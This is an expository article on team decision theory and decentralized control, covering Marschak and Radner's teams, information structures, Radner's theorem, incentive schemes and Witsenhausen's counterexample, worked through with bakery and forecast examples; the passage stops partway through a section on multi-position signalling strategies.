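# Team decision theory, decentralized control and limited-memory decision models

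## One goal, several decision-makers, different information

Team decision theory is the study of groups whose members want the same outcome, know different things, and must each act on what they know. It began in economics in the 1950s, where the group was a firm. In the 1960s, control engineers took it up for machines and networks with several controllers. The standard book, by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, defines a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2011). Few real organizations fit this definition. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), Marschak called the team "a particularly simple form of organization" and studied it as a first step towards harder ones.

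*Some Team Models of a Sales Organization*, a 1961 paper by C. B. McGuire, was an early attempt to apply team theory and dealt with the sales force of a wholesale bakery. A bakery is also a useful example for what follows, since one person hears the telephone orders, another sees the queue, and all the takings go into one till.

### The problem in symbols

The state of the world, x, is everything that matters and that nobody on the team controls: demand, the weather, the error in a measuring instrument. The team has a probability for each value x might take. Member i sees an observation yᵢ, which is usually only a small part of x. A policy gᵢ is a rule that assigns an action to everything member i might observe, so the member's action is gᵢ(yᵢ). A joint policy is one policy for every member. The common payoff U is a number that depends on the state and on everybody's actions together. The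 members normally choose the joint policy together, before anyone observes anything, and their problem is to

maximize E[U(x, g₁(y₁), …, gₙ(yₙ))] over the policies g₁ to gₙ,

where E stands for the average over all states, each weighted by its probability. The unknowns are whole rules. Nobody can pick member 1's best action for one observation without settling what member 2 will do for every observation that might accompany it.

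The remaining ingredient is the information structure, which specifies "who knows what about the system and when" (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013, *Decentralized stochastic control*), including how earlier actions affect later observations. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, points out that the members must also share one probability distribution over the states. Two partners who both want the bakery to prosper but disagree about how likely rain is fall outside the theory.

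In *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, Mahajan, Martins and colleagues give an example with three states that is small enough to solve by hand. Member 1 can tell only whether the state is state 1, and chooses up or down. Member 2 can tell only whether it is state 3, and chooses left or right. The entries are losses, as is usual in engineering, so the team wants the lowest average, which is equivalent to maximizing the average payoff.

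| State | Probability | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each member has two possible observations and two actions, so each has four policies and the team has sixteen joint policies. In the best one, member 1 goes up in state 1 and down otherwise, while member 2 goes left in state 3 and right otherwise. The losses in the three states are 0, 1 and 0, and the expected loss is 0.3. Each loss happens to be the lowest entry in its row, so one person who knew the state exactly could do no better.

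That result is a coincidence of these particular losses. If we swap the losses for "up, left" and "down, left" in state 3, so that they become 0 and 1, a fully informed person would still lose 0.3 on average, by playing down and right in state 2 and up and left in state 3. Member 1 cannot tell those two states apart, so must choose the same action in both. The best joint policy is unchanged, but it now loses 0.7 on average, which is 0.4 more than a fully informed person would lose, because the members do not pool their information.

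Sixteen joint policies are easy to check, but the same pair would have 1,048,576 if each member had ten possible observations instead of two. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The problem is NP-hard even when each member acts only once.

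### Neither a game nor a single decision

The members of a team share one payoff. In a game, each player has their own, and much of the theory is about what players will do to each other. Groves notes in *Incentives in Teams* (1973) that the standard team problem has no incentive problem because it has no conflict of interest. No member has a reason to lie about an observation or to shirk. The remaining difficulty is acting well together when members have different information.

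A single decision-maker does not have that difficulty either, because one person holds all the information. If the bakery's staff could pool everything they saw at no cost and without delay, one person could make all the decisions. Radner (2018), in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, accordingly places team theory between individual decision theory under uncertainty and game theory.

### The best plan, and a plan that nobody can improve alone

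Suppose two members each choose A or B, and neither observes anything. The team's payoff is:

| | Member 2 chooses A | Member 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 chooses A | 2 | 0 |
| Member 1 chooses B | 0 | 1 |

Both choosing A is the team optimum, a joint policy that no other joint policy beats in expected payoff. Both choosing B earns a payoff of 1, half as much. It is still a person-by-person optimum, a joint policy that no change in one member's policy alone can improve, because the payoff falls to 0 if either member switches to A alone.

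Every team optimum is also a person-by-person optimum, because a plan that no other plan beats can't be improved by changing one member's part. But not every person-by-person optimum is a team optimum, so Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, treat the person-by-person condition as necessary but not sufficient. Game theorists call the same condition a Nash equilibrium, here in a game whose players all receive the same payoff.

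People who plan together wouldn't settle on B if they had only four joint policies to compare. When a problem is too large to search in full, the natural method is to improve one member's policy while holding the others fixed, then move to the next member, and repeat until nothing changes. If it starts at "both B", this method stops at once, because each member's choice is already the best one given the other's.

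The three-state example with the swapped losses has the same problem. If member 1 always goes up and member 2 always goes left, the average loss is 0.9. Neither member can lower it by changing policy alone, but the best joint policy has an average loss of 0.7. Some payoffs rule this problem out, such as the quadratic payoff of Marschak and Radner's team.

### Who affects what others see

In a static team, no member's action affects what another observes. Two branch managers who each look at their own bookings and order bread from the same oven are a static team. Their orders compete for space in the oven, but neither order changes the other manager's bookings. Ho and Chu allow the members of a static team to observe and act at different times, as long as no member's action affects another's information.

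In a dynamic team, at least one member's action affects what another member observes. For example, a baker works at night, and the bread a seller finds on the shelf in the morning depends on what the baker did. The analysis then depends on how much else the seller knows.

Information is classical when whoever makes a later decision knows everything that was known when the earlier ones were made. Suppose the baker leaves a full log of the telephone orders and the loaves baked. The seller adds the day's sales and passes the whole record to the owner, who sets tomorrow's prices. Because each person knows everything the previous ones knew, the team is in effect a single decision-maker.

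Partially nested information is a weaker requirement than classical information. If one decision-maker's action affects what another observes, the second must also know what the first knew when acting. Suppose two kitchens each supply their own shop, and each baker leaves a log of the orders only for the seller next door. Neither seller knows the orders that reached the other kitchen, so the information is not classical. It is still partially nested, because the only baker who affects what a seller finds on the shelf is the one whose log the seller has. A static team meets the requirement trivially, because nobody's action affects anybody's observations. Usage varies a little, and *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) reserves the term for structures that are not already classical.

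The log doesn't need to record how many loaves the baker made, because the two agreed on the baker's policy beforehand and a seller who knows the orders can work out the number. Ho and Chu use this to turn their partially nested teams into equivalent static ones. They subtract the part of each observation that comes from earlier actions, and what remains depends only on the state. This requires deterministic policies, because if the baker sometimes tosses a coin to decide, the seller can no longer work out the number of loaves from the orders.

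Without the log, the seller finds sixty loaves but doesn't know what the telephone orders were. This information structure is nonclassical, neither classical nor partially nested, because an action affects what a later member sees and that member lacks the information behind the action. The number of loaves may still hint at the orders. A baker who realizes this may bake slightly more or fewer loaves for the sake of the hint. Choosing an action partly to inform a later decision-maker is called signalling. Witsenhausen's counterexample shows how much difficulty signalling can cause.

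Hans Witsenhausen, the control theorist behind the counterexample, found a way to rewrite dynamic teams as static ones, even when their information is nonclassical. In the rewritten team, observations come from a fixed distribution that no action can influence, and a correction factor in the payoff accounts for how likely each observation was, given the earlier actions. Mahajan and colleagues state this for any dynamic team. However, Yüksel and Saldi (2017) note in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions* that the rewriting always works when the possible observations can be listed one by one, but can fail when one member sees another's continuously variable action exactly. Even where it works, it moves the difficulty into the payoff without removing it, and Mahajan and colleagues consider it of little practical use because so little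 is known about solving static teams in general.

### An agent who forgets

One person can count as several members of a team, because the mathematics requires only different decision points. In Witsenhausen's general model, as Yüksel and Saldi describe it, each action belongs to a separate decision-maker who acts once, so a person who acts on Monday and again on Friday enters the model as two members. Ho and Chu also count one person as two members whenever that person's information differs between the two occasions.

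This usually changes nothing in textbook problems, because most textbooks assume that a decision-maker remembers all earlier observations and choices. This assumption is called perfect recall, or no forgetting. Under it, Friday's member knows everything Monday's member knew, so the information is classical. Mahajan and Mannan define centralized control as having one controller with perfect recall. Dynamic programming can solve such problems by starting with the last decision and working backwards.

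Without the assumption, Monday's and Friday's members share a body and a payoff but not their information, so they are a team in the full sense. Suppose a driver parks in the morning and by evening has no memory of where. The garage has two levels, and the driver has time to search only one. Finding the car on level A, near the exit, is worth 2, finding it on level B is worth 1, and searching the wrong level is worth nothing. These are the same payoffs as in the A and B table, with the morning driver as member 1 and the evening driver as member 2. If the driver always parks on B and always looks on B, changing only the parking level or only the search level cannot improve the result.

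If the evening driver finds a ticket showing the level, that observation depends on the morning driver's action. If the morning driver chose the level after seeing how full each one was, and the ticket doesn't record how full they were, the evening driver sees the effect of the action without the information behind it. This one forgetful person can then be treated as a team with nonclassical information.

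Conversely, Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, observe that a team with common beliefs and preferences, but incomplete sharing of information, can be represented as a single rational individual with imperfect recall. The equivalence requires the individual's earlier and later selves to want the same thing, which rules out a dieter who expects to weaken by evening. The individual must also remember the plan even after forgetting the observations, so the equivalence does not cover a driver who forgets both the parking place and the parking habit.

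### Dates

Marschak's first paper on teams appeared in 1955. Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems* began to circulate as a discussion paper the same year and was published in 1962 under Radner's name alone. Witsenhausen's counterexample followed in 1968, and Marschak and Radner's book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, in 1972. In about 2000, computer scientists introduced decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs), which model a team acting over several steps on separate observations. The limited-memory influence diagram (LIMID), a decision graph whose arrows into a decision show exactly what the decision-maker knows when making it, dates from 2001.

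## Marschak and Radner's team with a quadratic payoff

In *Economic Theory of Teams*, Marschak and Radner asked what information an organization should gather, which of its decision-makers should receive it, and whether the better decisions justify the cost. The value of a piece of information depends on what the team would do with it, so much of the mathematics is about finding the best joint policy for a given information structure.

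Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, gives a small economic example of such a policy. Several managers each control one resource. Making one unit of a joint product takes one unit of every resource, and each resource also has a less valuable use of its own. Each manager knows only the supply of their own resource and must decide how much of it to commit to the joint product. If the managers commit different amounts, anything above the smallest amount is wasted.

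Suppose a bakery needs dough and oven time, both measured in batches. The two supplies are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A baked batch is worth 1, while a batch of raw dough or a rented-out oven slot brings in 0.25. Arrow proves that the best rule is for every manager to commit supply up to the same ceiling and put the rest to its other use. Raising the ceiling by one batch gains 1 when both supplies exceed it and costs 0.25 for each supply that exceeds it. If c is the ceiling as a fraction of 100, the expected gain equals the expected cost when (1 − c)² = 0.5(1 − c), so the best ceiling is 50 batches.

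With that ceiling the bakery earns 35.4 on average. It would earn 33.3 if both managers committed everything and 25 if neither committed anything. If each manager also knew the other's supply, both would commit the smaller of the two amounts and the bakery would earn 41.7. Exchanging supply figures is therefore worth about 6.25, and the bakery should do it only if it costs less.

Team theory takes a limited amount of communication as given and looks for the best rules under it. Arrow contrasts this with the older economics of planning, which justified decentralization by the cost of sending information but still looked for procedures that reach the fully informed optimum. In his example, the standard procedures would reveal every supply in their first round.

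Arrow could reduce his problem to finding a single number, the ceiling, but the unknowns are usually whole functions. The standard way to make them manageable is to assume a quadratic payoff, whose derivatives are linear. In *Quadratic Teams, Information Economics, and Aggregate Planning Decisions*, Kriebel (1968) used teams with quadratic payoffs to study the value of information within organizations. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) gives his enterprises quadratic production functions and notes that these can approximate production functions in general.

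### Two managers and one uncertain demand

Two branch managers supply the same market. Let x be the amount by which tomorrow's demand will differ from its usual level, and let u₁ and u₂ be the changes that the managers make to their usual orders. The two changes should add up to x, but changing an order is itself costly, so the team's cost is

(u₁ + u₂ − x)² + u₁² + u₂².

Manager i sees a forecast yᵢ = x + vᵢ, where x is the demand change and vᵢ is an error. The variables x, v₁ and v₂ are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Neither manager sees the other's forecast.

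Hold manager 2's policy fixed. Manager 1, who has seen y₁, wants the u₁ that makes the average cost lowest, so the derivative of that average must be zero: 2E[u₁ + u₂ − x | y₁] + 2u₁ = 0. The notation E[· | y₁] means the average given what manager 1 saw. Dividing by 2 and rearranging gives

2u₁ + E[u₂ | y₁] = E[x | y₁].

Demand and forecast error have the same variance, so on average half of any forecast reflects demand and half is error, and E[x | y₁] = y₁/2. This is also manager 1's best guess of manager 2's forecast, because the error v₂ averages zero. With the linear policies u₁ = ay₁ and u₂ = ay₂, the condition becomes 2a + a/2 = 1/2, so a = 0.2. Each manager changes the order by a fifth of the forecast change.

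When both managers use the coefficient a, the expected cost is 10a² − 4a + 1, which is 0.6 at a = 0.2. Without forecasts, the managers do best to leave their orders unchanged, at a cost of 1. If they could pool their forecasts, each would order (y₁ + y₂)/9 and the cost would be 5/9, or about 0.556.

If each manager makes the natural mistake of assuming that the other has seen the same forecast, their orders respond too weakly to the forecasts. Manager 1 expects manager 2 to make an identical change, so the condition becomes 3u₁ = y₁/2 and the coefficient is 1/6. But when manager 1 sees a forecast of 3, manager 2 sees only 1.5 on average and responds half as strongly as manager 1 expects. The mistake raises the cost from 0.6 to 0.611, a small loss in this example that comes entirely from a wrong belief about what the other person knows.

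The managers can also find the coefficient by taking turns choosing the best reply to each other's rule. If manager 2 uses the coefficient b, manager 1's best coefficient is (1 − b)/4, and the same formula gives manager 2's best reply to manager 1. If manager 2 starts by ignoring the forecast (b = 0), the successive replies are 0.25, 0.1875, 0.2031 and 0.1992, each four times closer to 0.2 than the one before. The cost is 0.75 after one reply, 0.609 after two and 0.6006 after three. This method is known as single policy updating in work on limited-memory influence diagrams. In this example it converges to 0.2 even from a nonlinear starting rule, as long as the rule's average squared value is finite.

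### Radner's theorem

The condition for a = 0.2 only ensures that neither manager can do better alone, and the last section showed how far such a plan can be from the best one. Radner proved in 1962 that for a large class of teams, any such plan is the best one. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies for a Class of Static and Sequential Dynamic Teams*, summarize his result. If a static team's cost is continuously differentiable and strictly convex in the actions, the team has an optimal joint policy, which is also the only person-by-person optimum. Strictly convex means that the cost halfway between any two different sets of actions is always lower than the average of their two costs. The theorem also requires local finiteness, which roughly means that the expected cost stays finite when the members change their policies a little.

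The argument is short. Take a joint policy (g₁, g₂) that neither member can improve alone, and compare it with any rival (g₁ + h₁, g₂ + h₂). Move from one to the other gradually, by a fraction t that grows from 0 to 1. In a static team this changes the actions but not the observations, so in every state the actions move along a straight line, and the expected cost is a convex function of t. Its slope at the start is

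E[c₁h₁(y₁)] + E[c₂h₂(y₂)],

where cᵢ is the derivative of the cost with respect to member i's action. Member 1 cannot improve alone, so c₁ averages zero whatever value y₁ takes. Since h₁ depends only on y₁, the product c₁h₁(y₁) averages zero as well, and the same goes for member 2. The slope is therefore zero, and a convex curve that starts out flat never falls. No rival can cost less.

Differentiability allows the slope to split into one term per member, and the regularity condition allows the derivative to pass inside the average. The static structure matters because in a dynamic team a change in member 1's policy also changes what member 2 sees, so the actions no longer move in a straight line. Ho and Chu's partially nested teams avoid this difficulty because they reduce to static ones. The difficulty remains in Witsenhausen's counterexample, where the best policies are not linear even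 though the cost is quadratic and the variables are normal.

In a static team with a quadratic cost and normal signals, the best policies are linear. The best guess of one normal variable from another is a linear function, so the best reply to a linear policy is also linear. Matching the coefficients, as in the forecast example, gives a set of linear equations. By Radner's theorem, the policies that solve them have a lower expected cost than any others, linear or not.

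This depends on the normal distribution. Suppose demand can only rise by 1 or fall by 1, with equal probability, while the forecast errors stay normal. The best guess of x is then the S-shaped function tanh(y), since even a very high forecast cannot mean a rise of more than 1. Radner's theorem still applies, but the optimal policy is curved. The coefficient 0.2 still gives the best linear rule, with an expected loss of 0.6, because the expected loss of a linear rule depends only on means, variances and correlations. *Near-Optimality of Linear Strategies for Static Teams with 'Big' Non-Gaussian Noise* (2016) shows that linear rules can be nearly optimal under non-normal noise that has a great many components.

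de Waal and van Schuppen see two uses for the theorem. It gives a way to verify that a policy is optimal, by checking one member at a time, and it suggests an algorithm, the turn-taking described above. They add that Krainak, Speyer and Marcus later replaced local finiteness with a weaker condition. The change matters for costs that grow very fast. Speyer, Marcus and Krainak (1980), in *A Decentralized Team Decision Problem with an Exponential Cost Criterion*, studied a static team whose cost is an exponential function. With such a cost and normal noise, a slightly stronger reaction to the signals can push the expected cost from a finite number to infinity.

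### Costs with corners

Without differentiability, convexity is not enough. Let two members who observe nothing choose numbers u₁ and u₂, at a cost of

2|u₁ − u₂| + |u₁ + u₂ − 2|.

This cost is convex. At (0, 0) it is 2. If member 1 alone moves up by a small amount e, the mismatch term rises by 2e and the term for the total falls by only e, so the cost rises. Moving down raises both terms. The same holds for member 2, so (0, 0) is a person-by-person optimum, even though the cost is 0 at (1, 1). Every point with u₁ = u₂ is a person-by-person optimum, because the cost has a kink along that line. The members can lower the cost from there only by moving together.

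Replacing each |d| with √(d² + 0.0001) rounds off the corners, so the theorem applies again, but the search is slow. Members who start at (0, 0) and take turns moving will eventually approach (1, 1), but they need well over a hundred turns because the first move is only about 0.006 and the following ones are about 0.012 each.

Arrow's managers have the same problem, since their output depends on the smaller of two commitments. In the bakery version, if the oven manager never commits more than 30 batches, the dough manager gains nothing by committing more. Committing less doesn't help either, because each batch up to 30 has at least a 70% chance of finding a free oven slot, and a batch needs only a 25% chance to be worth committing. Every common ceiling from 0 to 75 is a person-by-person optimum. The bakery earns 34.4 at a ceiling of 75 and 25 at a ceiling of 0, where each manager commits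 nothing because the other commits nothing. Arrow finds the right ceiling by using the one-manager argument only for the form of the rule, then choosing the ceiling for everyone at once.

Choosing all the rules at once also works for other piecewise-linear costs. Radner (1959), in *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems*, shows by an example how to find a team's best decision functions for payoffs of this form using linear programming, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. In the two-number example, solving a linear program gives (1, 1) directly.

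Radner's theorem does not cover discrete choices. De Waal and van Schuppen point out that both the theorem and its later extension require actions that can vary continuously. A team cannot move gradually from a discrete plan such as "both choose B" to another plan, and finding the best joint policy in discrete static teams is hard in general.

### The value of an information structure

Varaiya thought results of this kind "of mild interest only", because they take the information structure as given and he wanted to compare structures. He defined the value of an information structure as the expected payoff of the best joint policy it permits, which brings the theory back to Marschak and Radner's question. Improving the information is worthwhile when it raises this value by more than the improvement costs.

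In the forecast example the payoff is the cost with a minus sign, and the best policies are easy to calculate for several structures.

| What the managers know | Best orders | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Manager 1 knows y₁, manager 2 knows nothing | y₁/4 and 0 | 0.75 |
| Both know y₁ only | y₁/6 each | 0.667 |
| Each knows only his or her own forecast | y₁/5 and y₂/5 | 0.6 |
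| Manager 1 knows y₁, manager 2 knows y₁ and y₂ | y₁/6 and y₁/12 + y₂/6 | 0.583 |
| Both know y₁ and y₂ | (y₁ + y₂)/9 each | 0.556 |
| Both know x | x/3 each | 0.333 |

Without pooling, the two forecasts save 0.4, which is 90% of what they save when the managers pool them. Pooling therefore adds relatively little to the benefit of having the forecasts.

The value of a message also depends on which other messages the team sends. If only manager 1 passes on a forecast, the cost falls by 0.017. If manager 2 then replies with the other forecast, it falls by a further 0.028. The second message saves more because once both managers know both forecasts, they can split a correction that one would otherwise make alone, and large changes to an order are disproportionately expensive. Suppose each message costs 0.02. One message alone costs more than it saves, but two messages cost 0.04 and save 0.044.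 A company that tried out one channel at a time would therefore install neither, much as two members who change their policies one at a time can miss a better joint plan.

No single ranking of structures suits every team. In the table, separate forecasts are better than a forecast shared by both managers, because independent errors partly cancel. But if a mismatch between the two orders is also costly, adding 2(u₁ − u₂)² to the team's cost, separate forecasts cost 0.714, while the shared forecast still costs 0.667 because it leads both managers to the same order. Varaiya therefore prefers to ask when one structure is at least as good as another for every payoff. Arrow cites David Blackwell's definition of "more informative", under which the more informative signal always gives the higher expected payoff. Many pairs of signals cannot be compared this way. Varaiya expected most of the single-agent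 results to be difficult to extend to teams.

In *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (1972), Groves and Radner studied how much information a team needs to share when its enterprises draw on one scarce resource. They treated prices and demands as messages between the enterprises and a resource manager. In one of their results for quadratic production, as Groves later summarized it, the manager announces a price based on the total supply, and each enterprise replies with the amount it would buy at that price. The team can then do as well as if every enterprise had reported all its technical details.

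Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, compared two arrangements for a team with many production processes that share resources. In the first, the resource manager allocates with full information, while each process manager decides on local information alone. In the second, everybody has full information. They found that if the processes vary independently and follow the same probability distribution, then, under some regularity conditions, the extra communication among process managers adds almost nothing to the average output per process once the team is large. Intuitively, the average of many independent reports is predictable in advance, so a manager learns little from receiving them.

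The result depends on that independence. In the forecast example, the two managers face the same x, so each has something to tell the other about it. A heatwave that affects every shop in a bakery chain likewise gives the shop managers something to tell each other. The result also concerns the average gain per process, so a tiny gain in each of ten thousand processes may still justify a telephone line.

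Varaiya could name only two application papers that other authors regularly cited, one on airline reservations and McGuire's on the sales force. He suspected there were so few because finding the best rules for a team seemed to take considerably more computation than solving the same problem for one decision-maker. A designer would therefore choose a team only when physical or institutional constraints ruled out central control.

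### Members with interests of their own

All of this assumes the members want the same thing. Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, calls this a common simplifying assumption and notes that much of the interest of incentive theory comes from dropping it. In the forecast example, suppose each manager pays for changes to his or her own order and bears only half the cost of missing the demand. Each manager then ignores the part of the benefit that goes to the other. The coefficient falls from 1/5 to 1/7, and the total cost rises from 0.6 to 0.633, a larger loss than when the managers misjudged each other's information.

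Groves replies that the head of an organization can choose payments that lead self-interested employees to behave like a team. The simplest scheme pays a wage only to those who do the right thing, but the head must then know what everybody should have done, which Groves considers unreasonable in a complex organization. Profit-sharing requires much less knowledge. If the head adds up the managers' costs and charges each of them half, each wants the total to be low, and the coefficient returns to 1/5. However, everybody then pays for one person's bad decision. Groves's model also assumes that any positive share is enough to motivate people, so it leaves out managers who would rather work less than earn one per cent of the gain.

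His main scheme is for a conglomerate whose units affect each other only through a decision by the head. Each manager keeps the unit's own profit. The head also pays the manager the profit it expects the other units to make, based on all the reports, minus a fixed charge. Suppose a spare oven would earn 30 for shop 1 and 50 for shop 2, and only the shop managers know these figures. If both report honestly, shop 2 gets the oven and manager 1 receives 50 before the fixed charge. If manager 1 claims 60, shop 1 gets the oven and earns 30, but manager 1 no longer receives the payment of 50. Manager 1 therefore loses 20 by lying, and the head doesn't have to check the reports.

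Groves proves that under this scheme each manager does best by reporting accurately and making the right decision, as long as the others do the same. The proof assumes that the units' private observations are independent and that the best joint plan leaves each manager with a single best policy. Maskin shows that in a simpler version, where managers only report, honesty is best whatever the others say. That version assumes that each manager values money the same way whatever the decision, and that each manager's profit depends only on his or her own information. If manager 2 knows about a road closure that would reduce what shop 1 earns from the oven, honesty is no longer always best. Maskin credits Radner and Steven Williams with showing that honesty is still always best only when such outside knowledge changes a manager's profit by the same amount whatever the head decides.

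Hidden effort is a further difficulty. An employer who sees only the output must pay more when output is high, so a risk-averse employee has to bear some risk, and the arrangement falls short of the best possible. Radner showed in the 1980s that if the two deal with each other indefinitely and are patient enough, they can come as close to the best arrangement as they like, though in Maskin's version of the model they never quite reach it.

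## Witsenhausen's counterexample

The best policies in the forecast example were linear, and in the 1960s some control theorists expected this to hold much more widely. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, states their conjecture that nonlinear rules have no advantage over linear ones if the system responds linearly to the controls, the cost is quadratic and the noise is normal. He points out that the existing proofs covered only a single station with perfect memory. He shows that the conjecture is false without that restriction, using a counterexample with only two controllers who act once each.

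### Two controllers and one number

Nature draws a number x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x exactly and moves it to a new position f(x), which costs k²(x − f(x))². The second controller sees the new position plus a noise v, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. From this reading y = f(x) + v, the second controller makes a guess g(y) of the new position and pays the squared error. The team wants to minimize

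E[k²(x − f(x))² + (f(x) − g(f(x) + v))²].

The first controller knows x exactly, but its action adds to the cost. The second can act without adding a control cost but has only a noisy observation. The information is nonclassical because the first controller's action affects what the second observes, and the second does not know x. The cost comes entirely from this missing information, because if the second controller also knew x, the first could leave it unchanged and the second could give its exact value, making the total cost zero.

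The usual benchmark has k = 0.2 and σ = 5. Moving x to 0 then has an expected cost of k²σ² = 0.04 × 25 = 1.

### The best linear pair

Suppose the first controller multiplies x by a constant λ. The new position and the reading are both normal, so the best guess is also linear, g(y) = μy with μ = 25λ²/(25λ² + 1). The average squared error of this guess is also equal to μ, because the noise has variance 1. The total cost is

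(1 − λ)² + 25λ²/(25λ² + 1).

If the first controller does nothing (λ = 1), the team's expected loss is 0.9615. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) derives the exact minimum for linear rules in this case, 1 − k² = 0.96, which is barely lower. Two values of λ reach this minimum. At λ = 0.958 the first controller hardly changes the number and leaves the second to reduce it, and at λ = 0.042 the first moves it almost to zero. This tie occurs whenever kσ = 1 and k is below 0.5. Zhu and Başar call this a particularly unfavourable regime for linear policies, so linear rules perform close to their worst on the benchmark.

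Neither controller can improve the best linear pair alone. If f is linear, so is the best guess. If g is linear, the first controller who moves the number to u expects to pay

k²(x − u)² + (1 − μ)²u² + μ².

This is lowest at u = k²x/(k² + (1 − μ)²), which is again linear. With μ = 0.958 it gives u = 0.958x, the rule the first controller already uses. Witsenhausen concludes that a pair that is optimal among linear pairs is also optimal among all pairs in which at least one rule is linear. A pair can therefore do better than the best linear pair only if both its rules are nonlinear.

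The pair with λ = 0.042 passes the same test. So does a third pair, with λ = 0.303 and μ = 0.697, although its cost is 1.18, higher than when the first controller does nothing. If the controllers take turns improving their rules, starting from λ = 1, the rules converge to λ = 0.958, with a cost of 0.96.

### Why the cost is not convex

Radner's theorem, from the last section, guarantees that in a static team with a smooth and strictly convex cost, rules that no member can improve alone are optimal for the team. The theorem does not apply here, even though each stage's cost is quadratic, because the first controller's rule determines both the position that the second controller has to estimate and the reading it uses to do so.

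If the second controller always makes the best guess given the first controller's rule f, the cost depends on f alone. The cost is 1 if the first controller moves every x to 0, and 0.9615 if it leaves every x in place. The rule halfway between them, f(x) = x/2, has a cost of 1.112, made up of 0.25 for the move and 0.862 for the error. This is higher than either of the other two, so the cost is not convex in f. Halving x is a poor compromise because it incurs a cost for moving the number, but the second controller still cannot predict it or measure it accurately.

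Witsenhausen writes the second controller's lowest possible cost as 1 minus the Fisher information of the reading. This information is the average squared slope of the logarithm of the reading's probability density. A density with a single wide hump has gentle slopes and therefore little Fisher information, while one with two narrow, well-separated peaks has almost 1, the most that this noise allows. The first controller therefore has to balance keeping its movements small against making the readings fall into distinct peaks.

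### Two positions

To prove that linear rules are not always optimal, Witsenhausen let the first controller move every positive x to σ and every negative x to −σ. In the benchmark, σ = 5, so the second controller gets a reading y near 5 or −5. Its best guess of the moved value is 5 tanh(5y), which is practically 5 or −5 unless y is very close to zero. A wrong sign requires a measurement error of five standard deviations, so the second-stage cost is only about 0.00002. The cost of moving x is 2(1 − √(2/π)), which brings the total to 0.4043, less than half the cost of the best linear pair.

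The positions ±5 are further out than necessary. Moving all the positive values to one position costs least when that position is their average, 5√(2/π), or about 3.99. Using this position and its negative lowers the cost of moving to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363. The second stage now costs about 0.0016, so the total is about 0.365. Zhu and Başar find by numerical integration that the best two positions give a total cost of about 0.3648.

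A strategy that uses only two positions can be shown to beat every linear pair without numerical integration. The first controller moves the number to 4 or −4, and the second guesses 4 or −4 according to the sign of the reading. Moving the number costs less than 0.3634 on average. A wrong sign costs 8² = 64, but by a standard bound on the normal distribution, such errors are rare enough to add less than 0.0108 on average. The total is therefore below 0.3742, while the best linear pair costs exactly 0.96.

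### Signalling

Under the ±4 rule, the first controller moves x = 1 to 4, at a cost of 0.36. The move takes the number further from zero and would be pointless if the second controller also knew x. It lowers the total cost only because the second controller can tell 4 from −4 but cannot accurately read a number that may lie anywhere. The first controller is signalling through the number's position, since the controllers have no other channel.

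The two-point strategy works only if both controllers have agreed on it. Suppose they start from the linear pair with λ = 0.958. If the first controller switches to ±4 but the second keeps its linear guess, the cost rises from 0.96 to 1.31. If the second starts guessing 4 or −4 while the first keeps its linear rule, the cost rises to about 9. When both switch, the cost falls to 0.365.

With more than two positions, the first controller rounds the number to the nearest point on an agreed grid. Similarly, a baker might round every batch to the nearest dozen because the seller often miscounts by one or two. The seller can then recover the exact number of loaves, and the baker rarely has to bake more than a few extra.

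Rounding can be better by a very large factor. When k = 0.01 and σ = 100, movement adds little to the cost and x varies widely. The best linear pair then has a cost of 0.9999. If the first controller instead rounds x to the nearest multiple of 10, the average squared movement is about 8.3, which adds about 0.0008 to the cost. The second controller rounds the reading and gets the wrong multiple only when the noise exceeds 5, which adds about 0.00006. The total is roughly a thousandth of the linear cost. Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that this factor grows without limit for suitable sequences of parameters.

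Linear rules can be optimal even when information is nonclassical. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) summarizes a 1987 result by Bansal and Başar that, for a family of such problems, linear rules are optimal if the cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product, because (f(x) − g(y))² includes the term −2f(x)g(y).

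The product disappears if the second controller has to guess the original x instead of the new position. Among signals of a given average strength, a scaled copy of x is the closest to x, so it requires the smallest change from the first controller. A standard result of communication theory is that no other signal of that strength would let the second controller guess x more accurately. The first controller therefore still signals, but linearly. In Witsenhausen's problem, the first controller can also change the quantity that the second has to guess. Moving every x to one of a few positions destroys most of the information about x, but this doesn't matter because the second controller doesn't have to recover x.

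### Staircases and numerical records

Adding positions shortens the moves but also brings the positions closer together, which makes them easier to confuse. In the benchmark, suppose the first controller uses the three positions −7, 0 and 7, sending x to 0 when it lies between −3.5 and 3.5, and the second controller picks the position nearest to the reading. Moving then contributes 0.200 to the cost and errors contribute 0.017, for a total of 0.217, well below what two positions can achieve.

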